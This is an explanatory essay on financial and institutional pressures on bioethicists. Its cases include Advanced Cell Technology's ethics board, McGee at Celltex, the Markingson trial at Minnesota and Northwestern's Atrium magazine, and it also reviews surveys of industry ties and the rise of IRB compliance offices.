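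Advanced Cell Technology, a small company in Worcester, Massachusetts, wanted to take stem cells from cloned human embryos. Ronald Green, a professor of religion at Dartmouth College, recalls in *Under advisement* that he volunteered to help after the company's head, Michael West, gave a presentation on the apparent immortality of sperm and egg cells and the cures that might come from understanding it. By July 2001 Green was chairing a board of 11. Boyce put Green's fee at $200 a day.

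West told Elias that shareholders would consider it irresponsible to give the board a veto. Green thought the board's power was its ability to protest publicly if the company broke its guidelines. But Green declined to give Elias a copy of the guidelines, and people who haven't seen them can't tell when the company breaks them. Judging by Green's summary, most of the rules seemed to deal with handling eggs and embryos. Staff had to count, photograph and videotape the eggs, and destroy any embryo before its fifteenth day in front of two researchers who were not running the experiment. Elias noted that after two weeks the cells begin to specialise and lose much of their value to scientists, so the time limit did little to restrict the company's research. None of the rules covered whether the company should be doing the research. John Evans described this kind of narrowing in the debate over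 genetic engineering.

By then Glenn McGee, an assistant professor of bioethics at the University of Pennsylvania, had already left the board. The Daily Pennsylvanian's *Bioethics professor loses his job, only to find his philosophy* (2001) recounts that a reporter asked him about an unnamed company's decision to clone a gaur, an endangered wild ox. McGee said the company was overstepping its bounds, then learned that it was Advanced Cell Technology. He resigned in October 2000 with a letter complaining of "no systematic effort" to keep the board informed, and released the letter in July 2001.

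McGee told the student newspaper that the company had kept the experiment secret, patented the cloning of endangered animals and misled the public about the outcome. The last complaint could not have prompted the resignation, because the cloned calf was not born until January 2001 and died within days. McGee also said that the company had since been using the board for public relations. McGee called the fee "piddly" and thought that dwelling on it gave ethicists an excuse to ignore the greater attraction of being close to the action.

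Green replied in Boyce's article that the company had convened the board to consider stem cells from cloned human embryos, not animal research, and that it listened to the board's advice. West said that the company valued the help. Green and McGee could both have been right, because a company can consult its advisers carefully on one subject and tell them nothing about its other projects. The public may still assume that the advisers have approved everything.

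Bioethics Today's unsigned reply to Elliott defended industry funding and credited it with helping bioethicists challenge companies. Its author mentioned having resigned as chair of this same board. That sounds like McGee, although Boyce and Elias both name Green as the chair in 2001. If McGee did write it, an ethicist who felt used by one company still believed several years later that company money did bioethics more good than harm.

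The argument about publicity resurfaced in August 2006, when Advanced Cell Technology announced in *Nature* that it had made stem cells by a method that need not destroy an embryo. Lehrman (2006), in *Hope, unfulfilled promises on stem cell work*, explained that the company had grown a stem-cell line from a single cell of an eight-cell embryo, but that the survival of the remaining embryo was only theoretical. Bioethics Today's *The Kevorkianization of Stem Cell Research* added that the scientists had destroyed all 16 embryos they used. It accused the company of sending its ethicist, Green, out to do public relations, and objected that news reports wrongly called him "unpaid".

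Green wrote that year that the work brought "no material rewards". The daily fee may have stopped by then, or Green may have thought it too small to count. The amount probably made little difference, because Green's stated reason for staying was a belief in West's medical vision. Someone with that belief will defend the company without pay, so abolishing the fee would not have made the board more independent. Scientific American's *Reading "White Coat, Black Hat"*, a review of Elliott's 2010 book, quotes West as saying of ethics advice that "it all depends on who you pick."

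### Celltex, Purdue and the problem of two roles

McGee's next dispute was over joining Celltex Therapeutics, a Houston firm that hired McGee in December 2011 as president for ethics and strategic initiatives. Celltex was helping to provide customers with unproven stem-cell treatments made from their own fat. BioEdge's *Bioethicist resigns from Texas stem cell company* (2012) traces the technology to the South Korean company RNL Bio. McGee was still editor-in-chief of the *American Journal of Bioethics*, which McGee had founded in 1999 and which had become the most cited journal in the field. This meant that an employee of a stem-cell company was helping to decide what the journal published, including on stem cells.

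Celltex announced McGee's appointment in a press release on 13 February 2012. The company said he would ensure that all its work met "the highest ethical standards", according to the *Nature* report excerpted in the Center for Genetics and Society's *Editor's Move Sparks Backlash* (2012). McGee had said he would leave the journal on 1 March, but many bioethicists criticised the overlap between the two jobs, and some also blamed the journal's editorial board and its publisher, Taylor & Francis. On 28 February McGee resigned from Celltex and announced it on Twitter. Richards, in *Bioethicist Resigns from CellTex*, also attributed the opposition to the conflict between the two jobs.

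The critics objected to the conflict of interest itself, not to a particular article that McGee had accepted or rejected for Celltex's benefit. In September 2012 the FDA warned Celltex that its cell product was a drug that needed federal approval, but McGee's advice to the company about this is not public. The affair gives some support to Thomas Donaldson's argument that reputation keeps ethics consultants honest, since colleagues' criticism ended the arrangement about two weeks after the press release. Reputation had no effect in the two months before the release, when few people knew about the job. Arguments about disclosure rules at bioethics journals followed.

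Before joining Celltex, McGee held a chair at the Center for Practical Bioethics in Kansas City, which became part of a much larger controversy over opioid painkillers. Elliott noted in 2001 that the centre, under its earlier name of the Midwest Bioethics Center, had announced a $587,870 project on research integrity funded by the Aventis Pharmaceuticals Foundation. Purdue Pharma, the maker of the opioid OxyContin, later donated to the centre and supported a chair in pain and palliative care. Myra Christopher, the centre's founding president, held that chair and campaigned for better treatment of chronic pain.

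Purdue had a great deal at stake in how doctors and regulators thought about pain. In 2007 its parent company's affiliate pleaded guilty to misleading doctors about OxyContin's risk of addiction. In May 2012 Max Baucus and Charles Grassley, the senior Democrat and Republican on the Senate Finance Committee, wrote to Purdue, two other manufacturers and several organisations that worked on pain, including the Center for Practical Bioethics, to ask about payments between them. The committee published no findings for more than eight years. *Fueling an Epidemic*, a separate report by Senator Claire McCaskill's staff in February 2018, counted almost $9 million in payments from five opioid manufacturers to 14 outside groups between 2012 and 2017, including $163,095 to the centre.

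The payments prove a financial tie, but not that the centre changed its views because of it. Doctors and ethicists were already arguing that hospitals left dying patients in needless pain before OxyContin went on sale in 1996, and many of them were right. Purdue could support people who sincerely held that view and help them reach a larger audience. The harm, if there was any, came from giving one side of a medical argument more staff and publicity just as evidence about addiction was building up for the other side. Healy suspected that companies selling antidepressants similarly drew their power less from buying opinions than from picking out useful ones and distributing them widely.

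### When the employer is a university

Most academic bioethicists depend more on a university than on any company, and the university may earn money from the research they criticise. The longest dispute of this kind took place at the University of Minnesota, where Elliott taught.

AstraZeneca was paying the university to recruit patients for the CAFE trial, which compared its antipsychotic drug Seroquel with two competitors in people who had recently become psychotic. In November 2003 Dan Markingson, who was 26 and severely delusional, faced commitment to a psychiatric institution. A court suspended the commitment on condition that he follow his treatment team's recommendations. Markingson's psychiatrist, Stephen Olson, was also running the trial at the university and enrolled him in it. It is unclear how freely Markingson could have refused. His mother, Mary Weiss, warned the researchers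 over several months that he was getting worse and tried to get him out of the study. Markingson killed himself in May 2004.

Elliott had played no part in the trial. After newspaper reporters in St Paul wrote about the death in 2008, he investigated it and published a long article in *Mother Jones* in 2010. Later that year he and several colleagues asked the university's governing board to order an independent investigation. The board declined, and university officials pointed out that earlier reviews, including an FDA inspection, had found no wrongdoing. Elliott kept campaigning in articles, public talks and letters for more than four years. In December 2013 the faculty senate voted for an outside inquiry into the university's research on people.

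The state's Legislative Auditor, James Nobles, published an investigation of the case in March 2015. He found serious ethical problems and numerous conflicts of interest in how the university had handled Markingson's participation. He also found that university leaders had been unwilling to discuss the case openly and had made misleading statements about the earlier reviews, which were narrower than the public had been led to think. The university stopped enrolling patients in its psychiatric drug trials until outsiders had reviewed them, and the head of the psychiatry department stepped down soon afterwards.

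The auditor did not conclude that the trial had caused Markingson's death, whereas Elliott, in a 2013 essay, had listed the CAFE study among misconduct cases "resulting in the deaths of human subjects". Markingson was already very ill, and all three drugs in the trial were approved treatments, so nobody can know whether ordinary care would have saved him. The auditor did, however, support much of what Elliott had been arguing about the conflicts of interest and the university's response to criticism.

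Elliott kept his tenured post throughout, but has described being shunned by colleagues and administrators. The university could delay an investigation for years without dismissing him, because it controlled the files and could keep repeating that the matter was closed. Tenure protected Elliott's salary but gave him no power to open an inquiry, which took a state official who had legal authority to obtain records and whom the university did not pay.

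A smaller dispute at Northwestern University in Illinois involved no drug company. Alice Dreger, a historian of medicine, had a part-time, untenured post in the medical school's bioethics programme, which published a magazine called *Atrium*. In 2014 Dreger guest-edited an issue on "bad girls", which included an essay by the disability scholar William Peace about a nurse who gave him consensual oral sex in a hospital in the late 1970s, when he was newly paralysed and afraid his sex life was over. The medical school had the issue taken offline. Dreger said administrators were worried about the brand the university shared with its hospital.

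Northwestern's medical school put the magazine back online in 2015, after Dreger and the magazine's editor had objected for more than a year and Dreger was ready to go public. The school then set up a committee, with a seat for public relations staff, to review future issues. Dreger regarded this as censorship and resigned in August 2015. Northwestern described the committee as ordinary editorial oversight, and a medical school does have some say over what appears under its name. But a university is supposed to protect scholars' freedom to publish, and Northwestern imposed this restriction without any threat from an outside funder.

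### Who exposed research abuses

Elliott wrote about the Minnesota case again in *The Occasional Human Sacrifice* (2024), a book about people who tried to stop abusive medical research. He was the only bioethicist among its main whistle-blowers.

| Research | Who spoke out |
|---|---|
| Tuskegee syphilis study | Peter Buxtun, who traced venereal disease cases for the Public Health Service |
| Hepatitis experiments on disabled children at Willowbrook, New York | Mike Wilkins, a doctor at the institution |
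| Whole-body radiation of cancer patients in Cincinnati | Martha Stephens, who taught English at the university |
| Untreated precancerous disease in women in Auckland, New Zealand | Ron Jones, a gynaecologist, with two hospital colleagues |
| Bone-marrow transplant trial at the Fred Hutchinson center, Seattle | John Pesando, a cancer doctor who served on its review board |
| Artificial windpipe operations at the Karolinska Institute, Stockholm | Four doctors who had treated the surgeon's patients or worked with the surgeon |

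The absence of bioethicists among the whistle-blowers is less damning in the older cases. Buxtun began complaining about Tuskegee in 1966, before there were bioethics centres, and Stephens published a report on the Cincinnati radiation study in 1972. By the 2010s, when the Karolinska operations took place, large medical schools routinely employed ethicists, so their absence is harder to excuse. But most whistle-blowers worked close enough to the patients or their records to notice that something was wrong, and an ethicist who teaches classes and sits on committees might never see either.

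Elliott is harsher, arguing in the 2010 book that if bioethicists often told powerful people what they did not want to hear, there should be at least a few examples of bioethicists punished for it. This is a fair challenge to a profession that describes itself as a critic of medicine. It is weaker as evidence of co-optation, because punishment would also be rare if employers tolerated criticism. One would need to know how many bioethicists had seen serious abuse and said nothing, and they have little reason to come forward.

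### Advice that companies asked for and used

Sciona, a start-up that sold genetic tests with dietary advice, paid an outside ethicist to review its marketing. The ethicist urged the company to rethink selling directly to consumers and to talk to Britain's Human Genetics Commission, an official advisory body. This advice challenged how the company made its money but led to no public quarrel. The account comes from Mackie and colleagues, who interviewed the company itself. They had hoped to measure how well such arrangements worked, but too few of the 13 firms in their study had evaluated them.

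In 2015 Janssen, the drug division of Johnson & Johnson, tried a more formal arrangement, in which New York University's medical school ran an advisory committee on compassionate use. The committee recommended which seriously ill patients should receive a drug that regulators had not yet approved. Arthur Caplan, who had moved to the university from Pennsylvania, chaired it. A company has to balance each of these requests against its limited supply and the needs of its clinical trials, and families with a large following on social media can put it under intense pressure.

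The committee's design dealt with several weaknesses of the biotechnology boards. Its members were about ten doctors, bioethicists and patient representatives from outside the company. Janssen's physicians first checked each request for things such as whether the patient could join a trial instead, and passed on the ones that qualified. They removed the patients' names so that fame or a publicity campaign would not help anyone. The committee agreed on its criteria in advance and applied them to every case. Janssen still made the final decision on each request.

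The first test involved daratumumab, a drug for the bone marrow cancer multiple myeloma. Caplan and colleagues described the pilot in the *Journal of Medical Ethics* in 2018. The committee recommended access for most of the patients it considered and turned others down, and Janssen later used the model for other drugs. The pilot showed that an outside panel could work quickly enough to handle urgent requests, and that a company would accept a process it did not fully control.

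It was also easy for the committee to be independent, because Janssen had little commercial interest in which patients received the drug and gained from being able to tell disappointed families that outsiders had considered their case. The committee did not rule on the drug's price, the design of its trials or whether Janssen should sell it at all. Caplan had also advised drug companies for years, so critics who distrusted those ties would not have regarded him as an outsider. The same safeguards would face a tougher test on a panel whose advice could lead the company to lose a product.

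### What the public disputes leave out

These cases show that organisations put pressure on bioethicists and seldom need to ask for a particular opinion. Lilly withdrew money after publication. Advanced Cell Technology left its board uninformed, and Northwestern gave public relations staff a say over a magazine. Minnesota's leaders refused for years to reopen a case. Each time, the ethicists or editors kept their views, but the organisation limited what those views could achieve.

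The cases can't show how common such pressure is. Ten public disputes could come from 20 conflicts in which half of the ethicists spoke up, or from 1,000 in which one in a hundred did. An editor who quietly drops a critical article to keep a donor leaves nothing for a reporter to find. The public disputes also over-represent people with tenure, a journal or a talent for publicity, because they could risk a fight and knew how to get an audience for it. A junior ethicist whose contract a hospital chose not to renew would probably not appear in any account.

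## Surveys and counts of financial ties in bioethics

Researchers studying industry ties in bioethics have counted journals' disclosure rules, review board members' ties to companies, and the grants that authors acknowledge. There is still no good count of the fees that companies pay bioethicists for advice, which are the payments critics worry about most.

### Disclosure at bioethics journals

In an early count in November 2002, the advocacy group Center for Science in the Public Interest (CSPI) looked at 53 bioethics journals and found only two that had published a requirement to disclose conflicts of interest to the journal and its readers. Of 89 bioethics organisations, only the University of Pennsylvania's Center for Bioethics had a policy on outside funding on its website. That centre was also writing a code of ethics for agricultural biotechnology, with money from Dow, DuPont and Monsanto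 and with industry officials on the drafting committee. The only organisation with a posted policy therefore had some of the best-known company ties in the field, and a centre that took no company money might never have needed a policy.

Disclosure rules later became more common. After the Celltex affair, five researchers collected the conflict-of-interest policies of 63 bioethics journals, including some that editors supplied privately, and published the results in 2018. They found policies for authors at 57% of the journals, for peer reviewers at 25% and for editors at 19%. Almost all the policies for authors relied mainly on disclosure, and very few journals explained what would happen to someone who broke the rules. Other researchers had found such policies at a much larger share of biomedical journals. Four of the five researchers listed their own current or past editorial posts at journals.

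Editors had the fewest rules even though they decide what a journal prints. Faggion (2025), in *The disclosure of potential conflicts of interest among editors*, checked whether editors publish their interests anyway. In late 2024, Faggion searched the websites of 82 ethics journals in medicine, business, engineering and other fields. Two had a statement about an editor-in-chief's interests, and one of those statements covered only one of the journal's two editors-in-chief. No journal had statements for its editorial board, and only 11 gave biographies of board members.

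Of the 82 journals, 67 said they followed the Committee on Publication Ethics and 53 said they followed the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors. But neither body gives clear instructions on how editors should make their own interests public, so a journal can follow both without publishing its editors' interests.

A missing statement is not evidence of a hidden tie, because on a website with no place for declarations, an editor with nothing to declare looks the same as one with a large consulting contract. Faggion cites a study of surgery journals that avoided this problem by matching editorial boards to payment records. Of 688 American physicians on those boards, 452 (65.7%) had received industry payments, while only 3.3% of the physicians reviewed had made declarations. Most of the surgery editors who declared nothing had therefore received payments. Ethics editors may well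 have far fewer ties, and Faggion accepts that financial conflicts could be more common at journals that publish company-funded research. Nobody has matched ethics editors to payments in the same way, so the number of ties is unknown, and the two statements among 82 journals measure only how open the journals are.

### Industry ties on review boards

Better figures exist for academics who sit on institutional review boards. Eric Campbell of Massachusetts General Hospital and colleagues published the first of two national surveys in 2006. Times Higher Education reported that they surveyed 893 members at 100 institutions and that more than a third admitted outside ties to industry. About 15% said that in the past year their board had considered a study sponsored by a company they had ties to, or by one of its competitors.

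Just over a third of the members in that position who answered a question about voting said they had voted on such a study at least rarely, and about a fifth said they always did. Those who had ever voted make up roughly one in twenty of all the members. Some of these votes probably broke the federal rule that bars members with a conflicting interest from voting. Others may not have, because the rule does not define a conflicting interest, and it is debatable whether a tie to a sponsor's competitor counts as one.

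The group repeated the survey in 2014 at the 115 most research-intensive medical schools and teaching hospitals. The share of members with any industry relationship was 37.2% in 2005 (of 439 members) and 32.1% in 2014 (of 493), which was not a statistically significant difference. If both groups were simple random samples, the true change could plausibly be anything from a fall of 11 percentage points to a rise of one. Industry ties were still not rare on these boards after a decade of scandals and new guidance.

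Some members may not have disclosed their ties because nobody asked them to. The Harvard Gazette (2009) described another study by researchers at the same hospital, which found that many boards did not require members to disclose industry relationships. Its lead author, Christine Vogeli, said that boards and medical schools can't manage relationships they don't know about.

For *Members of the Same Club* (2011), Klitzman approached 60 leading research institutions and interviewed 46 board chairs, administrators and members at 34 of them. Boards varied greatly in how they handled conflicts of interest. Members with a conflict might watch the discussion, join in or vote, and they often decided for themselves whether to step aside. Klitzman also heard about conflicts that a question about company ties would miss. A member may want to help a colleague's study or hold back a rival's, and a grant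 may benefit the member's department or hospital without adding to the member's own income.

Most members of these boards are doctors and scientists, so the one-third figure is a poor guide to how many bioethicists have industry ties. A cancer specialist who consults for drug companies may be the member who best understands a proposed cancer trial, so a complete ban on ties could deprive the board of needed expertise. That is a much weaker reason to let the specialist vote on a study sponsored by one of those companies, because the board can hear what he or she knows before the vote.

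### Who pays for bioethics research

In *Who's Buying Bioethics Research?* (2008), Richard Sharp and colleagues examined the funding of empirical articles, meaning those that report new data, in 14 bioethics journals from 1990 to 2004. Governments, private foundations and universities funded most of this work. Sharp and colleagues concluded that the available data did not support the widespread concern about industry co-opting bioethics research.

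In *Does Money Make Bioethics go ‘Round?*, De Vries and Keirns replied that the sample was too narrow for that conclusion. Empirical articles made up only about 5% of what the 14 journals had printed. The count also left out books, teaching, articles in medical journals and consulting that never leads to a publication. They gave the example of advisory boards on rationing that were meant to support the use of activated protein C, a sepsis drug that cost $6,000 to $10,000 per patient. Bioethicists could have sat on such a board without their work showing up in the count.

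The count also relied on what authors chose to disclose. Very few bioethics journals seem to have required disclosure for most of the period, judging by CSPI's figure of two out of 53. The lack of company names in the articles is therefore only weak evidence that companies were not involved.

Sharp and colleagues had left out theoretical work because it needs little money, whereas collecting data is often expensive. De Vries and Keirns were unconvinced because some interviews and text analysis cost no more than philosophy. *Funding and forums for ELSI research* gives Sharp some support. It covered 642 publications from 2003 to 2008 on the ethical, legal and social implications of genomics, and the empirical ones acknowledged funding more often than the rest. Overall, 66% reported no grant, and 16% named the National Human Genome Research Institute, a US government agency.

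But an article's funding is separate from its author's income. A philosopher who advises a biotechnology company two days a month can truthfully write that nobody funded a particular paper. Because a high share of the work is unfunded, a count of grants will miss most of the ways money could reach bioethicists.

The genomics count also found that the main topics differed according to the funding that authors reported. This could be because funders influence which questions scholars study, a narrowing that some bioethicists had warned Nell Boyce about, or because scholars apply to funders who share their interests. The largest funder was a government agency, so bioethicists can face this kind of pressure without a company sponsor.

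### Ethics practices inside companies

The interview study by Mackie and colleagues is the main attempt to count what companies themselves do about ethics. The researchers invited 19 bioscience firms and 13 agreed to take part. Four of the six that refused were pharmaceutical companies. The researchers chose firms they already knew had interesting ways of handling ethical questions, and said these firms did not represent the industry. They checked the interviews against documents and press coverage, and each firm approved its case study before publication.

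All 13 firms described ethical leadership as a key part of their approach. Six tried to assess candidates' ethical values in job interviews, and four included ethics in performance reviews. Two medium-sized firms relied mainly on outside ethics advisory boards. The firms were volunteers picked for their ethics programmes, so these figures show the range of what companies try but would be badly misleading as estimates for the whole industry.

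A long list of ethics programmes is also a poor measure of conduct. Merck had an ethics office, an anonymous staff helpline and performance reviews designed not to reward bending the rules. In 2004, after the study, it withdrew its painkiller Vioxx because of the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Mackie and colleagues cited the episode to show why companies need to be open about their science. They could not tell whether Merck would have behaved worse without its ethics office, because they had no comparable case without one.

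Boyd and Rogers based their complaint about the researchers' industry links on the article's own declaration of interests, which listed industry funding, direct links with some of the companies in the study, and money that some of those companies awarded afterwards. They pointed to strong evidence that medical research tends to favour its funders, and called it naive to assume that bioethicists were immune. But they conceded that nobody could confidently claim to have observed such a bias in industry-linked bioethics research, because nobody had analysed that research comprehensively.

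Mackie and colleagues replied that most of the study's money was public and that no team member with ties to a company had worked on that company's case study. They said that they had disclosed their funding, as was standard in clinical research, and that critics who doubted the results should replicate them. They also argued that if any link to industry disqualified a researcher, people with practical experience of companies could never study how to improve them.

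Keeping researchers away from companies they had ties to was a sensible precaution, but it offered less protection for the comparison across firms, which drew on all 13. Critics could also fairly ask for replication in principle, but they would need access to the companies, which are free to refuse.

### Surveys of bioethicists, and the limits of payment records

Large surveys of bioethicists have asked about their views and paid little attention to company money. *Bioethicists Today*, by Leah Pierson and colleagues, drew its respondents from speakers at the field's main American conference and people affiliated with American bioethics degree or fellowship programmes. Räsänen, Nissinen and Louhiala (2024), in *Comparing the results of two surveys on the views of bioethicists*, compared those results with their own survey of 200 scholars, recruited through journals that also publish authors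 from outside the United States. Their 60 questions covered subjects from euthanasia to vaccination. Neither survey included industry funding among its main topics.

The survey by Räsänen and colleagues is still relevant to selection effects, because respondents' answers differed by religious belief. Overall, 73.5% agreed that voluntary active euthanasia is morally permissible, but 75% of theists disagreed, compared with 3.7% of atheists. On abortion, 60.5% of theists and 10% of atheists disagreed that it is permissible. A company that wanted a particular answer on such a question could therefore make it more likely by knowing only whether each candidate was a theist or an atheist. Bioethicists may divide along different lines on drug prices or trial design, and the surveys do not show whether a company could predict those answers as easily.

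Researchers could survey bioethicists about company money. *Attitudes and practices of public health academics towards research funding* reports a similar survey in a neighbouring field, in which 33 of 166 respondents had received money from for-profit organisations in the previous five years, 14 of them from drug companies. When asked about hypothetical offers, respondents seemed most likely to refuse if the project directly concerned the funder's main business, such as tobacco control research funded by a tobacco company. A bioethics survey could use the email list that Wasserman and colleagues used to ask hospital ethicists about their pay, which reaches more than 1,000 people. It would have to ask separately about fees, board seats and gifts to a respondent's centre, and people with embarrassing ties might not reply.

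Payment records avoid that problem because companies report the payments. Since 2013, American law has required makers of drugs and medical devices to report most payments to physicians, which the government publishes in the Open Payments database. In *Financial ties between leaders of influential US professional medical associations and industry*, Moynihan, Albarqouni and colleagues (2020) used the database to trace the ties of 328 leaders of ten medical associations without having to rely on the leaders' own disclosures.

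The same method would miss most bioethicists. The law covers teaching hospitals and physicians, including dentists and some other licensed practitioners, and was later extended to physician assistants and several kinds of advanced practice nurse. It does not cover a philosopher, theologian or lawyer who advises a drug company. If a company paid Arthur Caplan, Ronald Green or Laurie Zoloth for advice today, the database would not list the fee under their names, since none is a physician. A gift to a university's philosophy department would normally be missing too.

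Open Payments can also miss small biotechnology firms, because the reporting duty generally applies to companies with at least one product covered by a federal health programme such as Medicare. A start-up like Advanced Cell Technology, which had no such product when it set up its ethics board, would not have had to report even a payment to a doctor. The database would include a physician who is also a bioethicist, but an entry marked "consulting" may not show whether the company wanted ethical or medical advice. A count of bioethicists' ties based on Open Payments would therefore be too low for the field as a whole, but might still overstate payments for ethical advice.

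### The comparison nobody has made

Nobody appears to have compared the conclusions of bioethicists with and without industry ties, a gap that Boyd and Rogers noted in 2006.

The closest evidence comes from medicine. Cochrane's *Conflicts of interest and recommendations in clinical guidelines* (2020) combined studies of documents that recommend drugs or devices. Overall, documents whose authors had financial conflicts were 1.26 times as likely to make a favourable recommendation (95% confidence interval 1.09 to 1.44). For opinion pieces, which most resemble bioethics articles, the ratio was 2.62. But that figure came from only 284 pieces, and its interval ran from 0.91 to 7.55, so the data are consistent with anything from a slightly lower likelihood of a favourable recommendation to a much higher one. Fifteen of the review's 21 studies may also have compared documents that differed in other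 ways, such as covering different drugs.

*Conflicts of interest and critiques of the use of systematic reviews* (Forsyth, Odierna and colleagues, 2014) is a better model for a study of bioethics because it examines arguments about policy. Systematic reviews pool the results of many studies, and governments sometimes use them to decide which treatments to pay for or how to regulate tobacco. Forsyth and colleagues found 59 articles with an opinion on this practice and classified 34 as supportive and 25 as critical. They then searched for undisclosed industry ties, using the authors' other publications from the previous three years and a list of scientists with corporate ties. They found ties in 80% of the critical articles and 35% of the supportive ones. Only 32% of the critical articles and 3% of the supportive ones included an explicit statement of an industry conflict, so a study that used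 only those statements would have missed most of the ties.

A bioethics version could start with questions that competent ethicists disagree on and in which companies have a clear interest, such as whether drug companies may give doctors gifts or advertise directly to patients. For each question, the researchers would decide in advance which answers favour industry. They would collect articles from medical and bioethics journals, remove names and funding statements, and have two people independently classify every article. Other researchers would search for the authors' financial ties in CVs, company announcements, court records and disclosures made elsewhere.

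Such a study would need to be large. Suppose that 50% of articles by authors with industry ties favour industry, compared with 40% of articles by authors without ties, a ratio close to Cochrane's combined figure. Researchers would need nearly 390 articles in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the shares were 60% and 40%, they would need about 97 in each. Bioethics may not have 390 articles by authors with known industry ties on suitable questions, which could be one reason nobody has done the study.

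Researchers would also need to compare what each author wrote before and after a first company payment to separate the effect of payment from that of selection. If the authors favoured industry just as often before the payment, selection would be the more likely explanation. If they favoured industry more often afterwards, and similar authors without ties did not, payment would become a more plausible explanation, although the company might also have shown them good evidence.

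## How research review boards became compliance offices

An institutional review board can stop a study, which no company's ethics adviser can do. Over the past 25 years or so, that power has passed from unpaid professors to salaried administrators at large American research institutions. Most of the early pressure for this change came from federal regulators who wanted stricter oversight, and companies did not bring it about by paying board members. The history shows that an ethics body can lose sight of its purpose even when no funder wants a particular answer.

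Babb has written the fullest account. She began a three-year term on Boston College's board in 2009 and found that she and the other professors depended on the office's staff to tell them what the regulations required. For her book she drew on records and surveys of the field and interviewed more than 50 people, most of them current or former board administrators. The rest included former regulators, consultants and professors who had served on boards. Administrators know best how these offices work, but they are also likely to believe that the offices need them, so the book is a better guide to how review changed than to whether patients became safer.

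### From volunteers to federal suspensions

In the early 1970s Senator Hubert Humphrey proposed a bill to create a National Human Experimentation Board, which would make rules, set precedents and review every federally funded medical experiment on people. The bill failed, and the 1974 Act left the work to local committees. PRIM&R, the professional association for people who run review boards, attributes this partly to Cold War reluctance to expand government. Local review let universities keep control of their own research and saved the government the cost of reviewing it.

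Until the late 1990s, an unpaid professor typically chaired the board, with one clerical assistant. Members took the ethical questions seriously but often gave little attention to the exact requirements of the regulations, so Babb calls this the era of "approximate compliance". This arrangement suited researchers, who answered to colleagues and filled in few forms. The federal office that oversaw the boards, then part of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), preferred educating them to punishing them. Meanwhile, medical research was becoming larger and more commercial. In June 1998 the health department's Inspector General warned that boards were reviewing too much, too quickly and with too little expertise, and that hardly anyone was checking whether their reviews worked.

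Several deaths made the warning hard to ignore. Nicole Wan, a 19-year-old student, died in 1996 after researchers at the University of Rochester gave her too much local anaesthetic during a study procedure. Jesse Gelsinger, 18, died in a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania in September 1999. Between 1998 and 2001 the federal office suspended some or all human research at Rush-Presbyterian-St. Luke's Medical Center in Chicago, Duke University's medical center, the University of Illinois at Chicago, Virginia Commonwealth University and Johns Hopkins University, among others. The Johns Hopkins suspension came a month after Ellen Roche, a healthy 24-year-old volunteer, died in an asthma study. The office suspended research at Duke because inspectors objected to how the board ran and recorded its reviews, not because of a death, and it let Duke resume within a week after Duke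 promised changes.

Universities that accept federal money make promises to the government about how they will conduct research on people, as Bledsoe, Sherin and colleagues explain in *Regulating Creativity* (2007). If a university broke those promises, the federal oversight office could withhold money from the whole institution, so one badly run board put hundreds of blameless projects at risk. The regulations had not changed, but in Babb's view, officials made violations much more expensive without clearly explaining what compliance meant. The officials benefited because they could now show Congress that they were acting.

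### A new profession

Institutions responded by reading the rules as strictly as possible and hiring people who knew them. In a 2007 survey by PRIM&R, more than half of respondents said their office had at least three full-time staff, and some had three times as many. An increasing share held postgraduate degrees. In another survey, the median cost of running a board at an academic medical centre was $781,224 a year, with salaries the largest item.

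Babb calls the result a compliance bureaucracy, meaning a non-governmental office whose specialised staff interpret and apply federal rules for their employer. Staff began to decide which studies were exempt from review and to tell researchers what to change before the board saw a proposal. The more experienced staff became voting members of the board and could approve lower-risk studies alone. Staff approved the research for Babb's book. Professors still make up most of the membership and debate the riskiest studies.

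The offices grew fastest at institutions with the most federally funded medical research, and much more slowly at liberal arts colleges, which had little such money to lose. This difference supports Babb's explanation, since a general rise in concern about ethics should have affected the colleges too. The evidence isn't conclusive, because medical centres also had more studies to review.

Certificates and accreditation soon followed. Administrators could become a "Certified IRB Professional", and the Association for the Accreditation of Human Research Protection Programs, founded in 2001, inspected institutions that paid for accreditation. Researchers took online courses, which gave universities a record to show an inspector. The historian Zachary Schrag complains in *Outsourcing Ethics*, his review of Babb's book for the American Association of University Professors, that such courses can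 teach little more than not to repeat the atrocities of Nazi doctors.

Administrators probably gained the most from these years. Their predecessors had been clerks, but they were now professionals with a say in how professors designed research. The organisations that trained and certified them grew too. Social scientists lost out, because many universities started interpreting rules written for medicine as strictly as possible and applying them to unfunded interviews and fieldwork. These universities sometimes demanded signed consent forms for a conversation.

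### Measuring speed

By the mid-2000s, strict review had become a serious obstacle to medical research, and the institutions that had built the new offices wanted them to work faster. The offices bought review software and standardised their procedures. In a comment on PRIM&R's review, a reader who works in the field quoted Babb on the new managerial language of "metrics, continuous quality improvement, and customer service."

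Drug companies could also send their trials to for-profit boards, which were known for competence and fast answers. In a 2020 review of the book for Jotwell, the legal scholar Edward Dove wrote that these boards now reviewed most privately sponsored biomedical research. University offices had to compete with them, and commercial standards spread through accreditation and administrators copying others. Sponsors got quick, predictable approvals, and the commercial boards' owners had a growing market. Some social scientists also benefited, because administrators campaigned for more flexible rules, which suited the wish to save money, and offices stopped treating every interview like a drug trial.

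Babb identifies goal displacement, in which people begin to treat a means as the purpose of their work, as one of the unintended results. A short turnaround is useful if the review is good, but an office that reports its turnaround every month and has no comparable measure of the quality of its decisions will probably try hardest to improve turnaround.

### Why the offices work on documents

Federal inspectors mainly check whether a properly constituted committee considered the required criteria and followed its own procedures, and for this they need written records. They seldom ask whether the board reached the right decision, because they have no authority to set ethical precedents. Babb bases this on interviews and two published reviews of the government's enforcement letters. A board that kept poor minutes could therefore get its university into trouble even if it had thought about a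 study more carefully than a board that documented every step.

Counting injuries to research subjects would be a better test of a board, but serious, preventable injuries are rare. Suppose a board reviews 1,000 studies a year, and one study in every 2,000 causes a serious injury that a better review would have prevented. The board should expect five such injuries in ten years. It would have about a one-in-eight chance of seeing two or fewer by luck alone, so even a decade with few injuries would be weak evidence that its reviews had improved. In 2011, Laura Abbott and Christine Grady reviewed 43 empirical studies of American boards and found a great deal about delays and disagreements, but no adequate evidence on how well boards protected people.

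Staff can improve the records within months, and the reward can be large even when inspections are rare. Take an invented example in which a university receives $200 million a year for research on people and has a 5% chance each year of a one-month suspension. Its expected loss is about $830,000 a year, slightly more than the median cost of a board in 2007. If good records remove that risk, the office pays for itself, even though in 19 years out of 20 there would have been no suspension without it. A sensible university could therefore spend heavily on paperwork without learning whether it protects anyone.

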